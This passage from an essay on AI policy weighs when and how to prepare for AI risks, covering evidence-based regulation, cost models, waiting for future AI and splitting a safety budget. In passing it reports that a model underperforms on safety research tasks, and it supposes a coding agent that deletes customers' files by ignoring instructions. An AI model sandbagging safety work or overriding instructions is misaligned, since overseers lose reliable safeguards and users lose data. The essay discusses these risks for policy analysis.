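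Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the Industrial Revolution. At its start, people could usefully have considered how to prepare for an industrial society, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They find social effects harder to predict than technical progress. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, described the AI of the following five years with what they call eerie accuracy, but was mostly wrong about how it would affect society. Many observers expected AI to manipulate elections, while few expected so many people to form relationships with chatbots.

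Laws are especially likely to fit future AI badly because legislators have to define what the laws cover. A Lawfare article warns that the definitions of AI in current bills may not cover future models. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that Anthropic thought in 2023 and 2024 that detailed laws would probably create pointless paperwork and miss the main dangers. The company instead supported disclosure rules, so that better evidence could guide later laws. Amodei also thinks that slowing AI development in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of the time to make later ones safe was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

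Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for compulsory testing modeled on aircraft regulation, with the power to block a model's release. Today's models are also worth studying, so extra time would be more useful than it was three years ago. This is a good argument that safeguards fit better when they are designed closer to the danger. But waiting also has a drawback. Amodei wrote in the same June essay that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

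A better answer to the problem of fit is to choose safeguards that would be useful in very different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor compare policies in this way:

| Measure | If AI develops like past technologies | If very capable AI becomes hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and early warning | Helps | Helps |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| More technical experts in government | Helps | Helps |
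| Open release of models | Helps, by spreading power and defensive tools | Could make control harder |
| Licences to build powerful models | Harms, by concentrating the market | Could help |

They call measures like the first three "no regret" policies and hope that people with opposing views of AI can agree on them. The third premise is sound for these measures. But the value of open release and licences depends on how the future turns out, and neither side can show that yet.

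Both sides can cite the encryption warning of December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, took it as a sign that AI will gain capabilities "in ways you were not considering in advance". If that is right, defenders need to prepare for surprises but have little hope of designing a precise defence against them.

### What preparation costs

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual way of comparing costs and benefits. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters use personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Amodei adds that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. An estimate is therefore meaningful only if the forecaster specifies which safeguards will be in place.

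These estimates are weak, but people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on a probability. In the cost model's main example, a government that waited faces an average cost of $216 million if the capability arrives. Someone who puts the chance of arrival at 0.1% should pay up to $216,000 for a safeguard that is certain to fit, while someone who puts it at 10% should pay up to $21.6 million. Their probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred, but both would buy a safeguard for $100,000 and refuse one for $30 million. They would disagree only about safeguards priced between $216,000 and $21.6 million.

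Slowing AI down could also slow medical research, and patients would die of diseases that the research might have cured. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this risk seriously. It is a strong reason to be careful about delaying AI, but it hardly counts against preparations that don't slow AI, such as improving the power grid or stockpiling respirators.

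Safeguards can also protect the companies that already dominate the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but objects to letting the head of the company winning the race set the pace. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that reaches US regulators through public comments, discusses a subtler danger called information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying large amounts of complex technical information. These are good reasons to be suspicious of licences and to make sure regulators have their own experts. They don't apply to most preparations outside the AI industry, such as a hospital's backups, which give no AI company an advantage.

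Repeated warnings can also lose their effect. If experts warn about ten unrelated threats and correctly give each a 5% chance, there is a 60% chance that none of them will happen. The public might then ignore the eleventh warning, even though the experts had made no mistake. Supporters of general defences can avoid some of this by emphasising everyday benefits. Clean indoor air and working backups are useful in an ordinary year, so nobody has to predict a catastrophe to justify them.

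### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had complained that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published a more careful version of this view, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. They said researchers should first list the risks, measure how much AI adds to each, and work out which responses would suit which conditions.

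A high standard makes sense for bans and licences. Narayanan and Kapoor defend it on the political ground that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, so policymakers who rely on existing studies will neglect dangers that are hard to measure.

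A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. By the usual statistical standard, nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is limited because there was already strong evidence by then that smoking causes cancer, whereas evidence about an unobserved capability really is missing. The tobacco history shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one is stalling.

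They also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. Readers should know about such ties, but both sides have them. Karnofsky, who favours early safeguards, discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' paper is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 process rules, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, commissioning independent risk assessments and documenting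 how to shut systems down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one.

They consider the burden of extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That is fair for a registration form but less so for an independent assessment, which takes expert time and may delay a release. Even then, the burden is modest for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

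The two sides have moved closer together. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking policies", and Bommasani has joined them in founding a research organisation that will measure AI's progress and effects. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all contributed to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues. The remaining disagreement is about what to do if the evidence is still unclear after governments have adopted such policies.

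Karnofsky proposes adopting rough safeguards early and revising them often, as software companies do with new products. In 2024 the realistic alternative to vague, provisional commitments was almost no commitments, since mature risk management can take decades to develop. This approach suits companies better than governments, because every change to a law can start a new political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggests that governments begin with institutes that can publish advice but have few powers to enforce it.

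### Leaving the work to later AI

Another sceptical argument is that the dangers are real but future AI will deal with them more efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine a strong version of it, which holds that the only problem worth working on now is alignment, or making AI do what people intend. On this view, no other preparation will matter if a hostile superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) takes over, and an aligned one can solve the remaining problems.

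They agree that waiting is sometimes right. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a manual search for new drugs today will matter only until then. Suppose a safeguard needs ten years of research at today's speed, and in three years AI will make the research ten times faster. A team that waits for the AI will finish in four years, while a team that starts now will finish in about 3.7. The three years of extra work will bring the safeguard forward by less than four months.

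The result is very different for work that AI can't speed up. If a safeguard takes five years to build, a team that starts now will finish in year five, and a team that waits three years will finish in year eight. MacAskill and Moorhouse give negotiating treaties, creating institutions and training officials as examples of work that may stay slow even with superintelligent help.

They also describe opportunities that will disappear. Before anyone knows which country will lead in AI, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it will have little reason to share. International agreements can also last a long time. The main treaty on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Today's decisions may therefore still bind people when much better advice is available.

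Even when later AI will do most of the work, people can prepare for it by collecting the data it will need. Governments can also change purchasing and privacy rules that would otherwise stop officials from using it in an emergency.

The argument for waiting also assumes that later AI will design safeguards honestly. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model underperforms on safety research tasks. A developer that relied on such a model to design its safeguards might get poor ones without realising it.

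Waiting is therefore reasonable for work that is mostly research, if the threat is unlikely to arrive before AI that can do the research and people will be able to check the results. Fixes for software flaws are easy to check, because testers can confirm that an attack no longer works. Work on the parts of a safeguard that are slow to build, such as a factory or a trained workforce, should start now even if AI will design the rest.

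Some people may also want to wait for better political conditions. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. That could be a good reason to postpone a vote that supporters would lose today. But legislators can take advantage of such a change only if someone has already drafted a workable law and trained people to enforce it.

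### A fixed budget and two dangers

Suppose an AI developer has $10 million left in its safety budget. Its coding agent sometimes deletes customers' files, and spending the money on a fix would prevent $30 million in losses. The money could instead pay for stronger barriers around all the company's agents, complete records of what they do and a quick way to shut them down. The engineers can't say what failure these measures would prevent. They guess that a severe one would do $5 billion in damage, and that the measures would have a 40% chance of preventing it.

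On these figures, the two options are equally good if the chance of a severe failure is 1.5%. The developer should fix the file deletions if the chance is 1% and build the defence if it is 2%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unnamed failure that precisely.

The choice is easier if the developer can split the money, because the first part of a budget often does the most good. Suppose $4 million would fix the most common cause of the deletions and prevent $24 million in losses. The other $6 million would buy simpler barriers with a 30% chance of stopping the severe failure. The average savings, in millions of dollars, would be:

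| Chance of a severe failure | Fix the deletions | Build the full defence | Split the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 30 | 4 | 27 |
| 1.5% | 30 | 30 | 46.5 |
| 6% | 30 | 120 | 114 |

Splitting the money is the best choice for any chance between 0.4% and 4.8%, and nearly the best at 0.2% and 6%, so the developer doesn't need a precise probability. But the result depends on the simpler barriers being useful. If barriers with a gap in them stopped nothing, the $6 million would be wasted.

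A sceptic could fairly object that the engineers made up both the $5 billion and the 40%, and that a big enough imaginary disaster would justify any defence. The developer could partly test the 40% by asking outside testers to stage several kinds of failure the engineers haven't seen and counting how many the barriers stop. The size of the disaster would still be a guess. If the loss were $500 million instead of $5 billion, splitting the money would be better than fixing the deletions only if the chance of a severe failure were above 4%.

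Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer to put most defences outside the developer, where banks, hospitals and software companies can protect themselves against many kinds of attack. That is sensible for misuse by customers, but outsiders can't easily put barriers around agents inside the developer's own network, and the Hugging Face incident shows that those agents can cause trouble outside it.

Before dividing the money, the developer should find out why its agent deletes files. If the agent ignores instructions that get in the way of finishing a task, a more capable agent with the same fault could do much more harm. Correcting that fault would then help with both the deletions and threats not yet identified. If the cause is a simple programming mistake, fixing it probably won't help against future threats.

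As in the cost model, the company's own interests may still lead it to the wrong decision. It would bear most of the $30 million, because customers who lose files can leave or sue. But if it expected to bear only 5% of the damage from a severe failure, it would split the money only if the chance of one were above 8%, whereas the threshold for society is 0.4%. Legal liability or a required minimum of general protection could close this gap, but better forecasts wouldn't.

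### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is about facts that people could measure: how soon attackers use a new capability, how often tests give a timely warning, how well general safeguards stop attacks their designers didn't expect, and how prepared society is today. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan said of preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." Amodei thinks policy is at least a year behind.

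Both sides are building ways to test their views. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their tests of AI agents into an early warning system for when agents become able to transform particular kinds of work. Kapoor and colleagues will also repeat their open-ended research tests on newer models. If reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, supporters of the slow-adoption view will have less reason to expect a long warning before AI speeds up its own development, though they could still argue that AI's effects on society will be slow.

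Other disagreements would remain even if people had perfect information and accepted the same numbers. Suppose one safeguard would certainly save 150 lives, while another costs the same and has a 1% chance of saving 10,000. The first saves more lives on average (150 compared with 100), but someone might still prefer the second because losing 10,000 people at once could destroy a whole community.

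The difference is greatest for human extinction. Some people count the loss of everyone who would otherwise have been born, which can make even a tiny reduction in the risk seem to justify almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that calculations with infinite losses tend to give absurd results. But someone who rejects those calculations can still think extinction is much worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

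People also disagree about who should bear the burden. Delaying AI could hurt patients waiting for a treatment, and hurrying it could endanger people who never chose to use it. Requiring a licence restricts developers' freedom in a way that paying for better hospital backups doesn't, so people who agree about every risk can still disagree about the licence.

Some disputes that seem to be about values are partly about facts. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the reaction to an August 2026 letter calling for slower AI development. Opponents of the letter say they want AI to move fast, but most signatories want progress at least as fast as the opponents have in mind. The signatories want to prevent a far greater acceleration, which many opponents don't seem to expect. Measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research could therefore settle more of this argument than another debate about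 whether progress is good.
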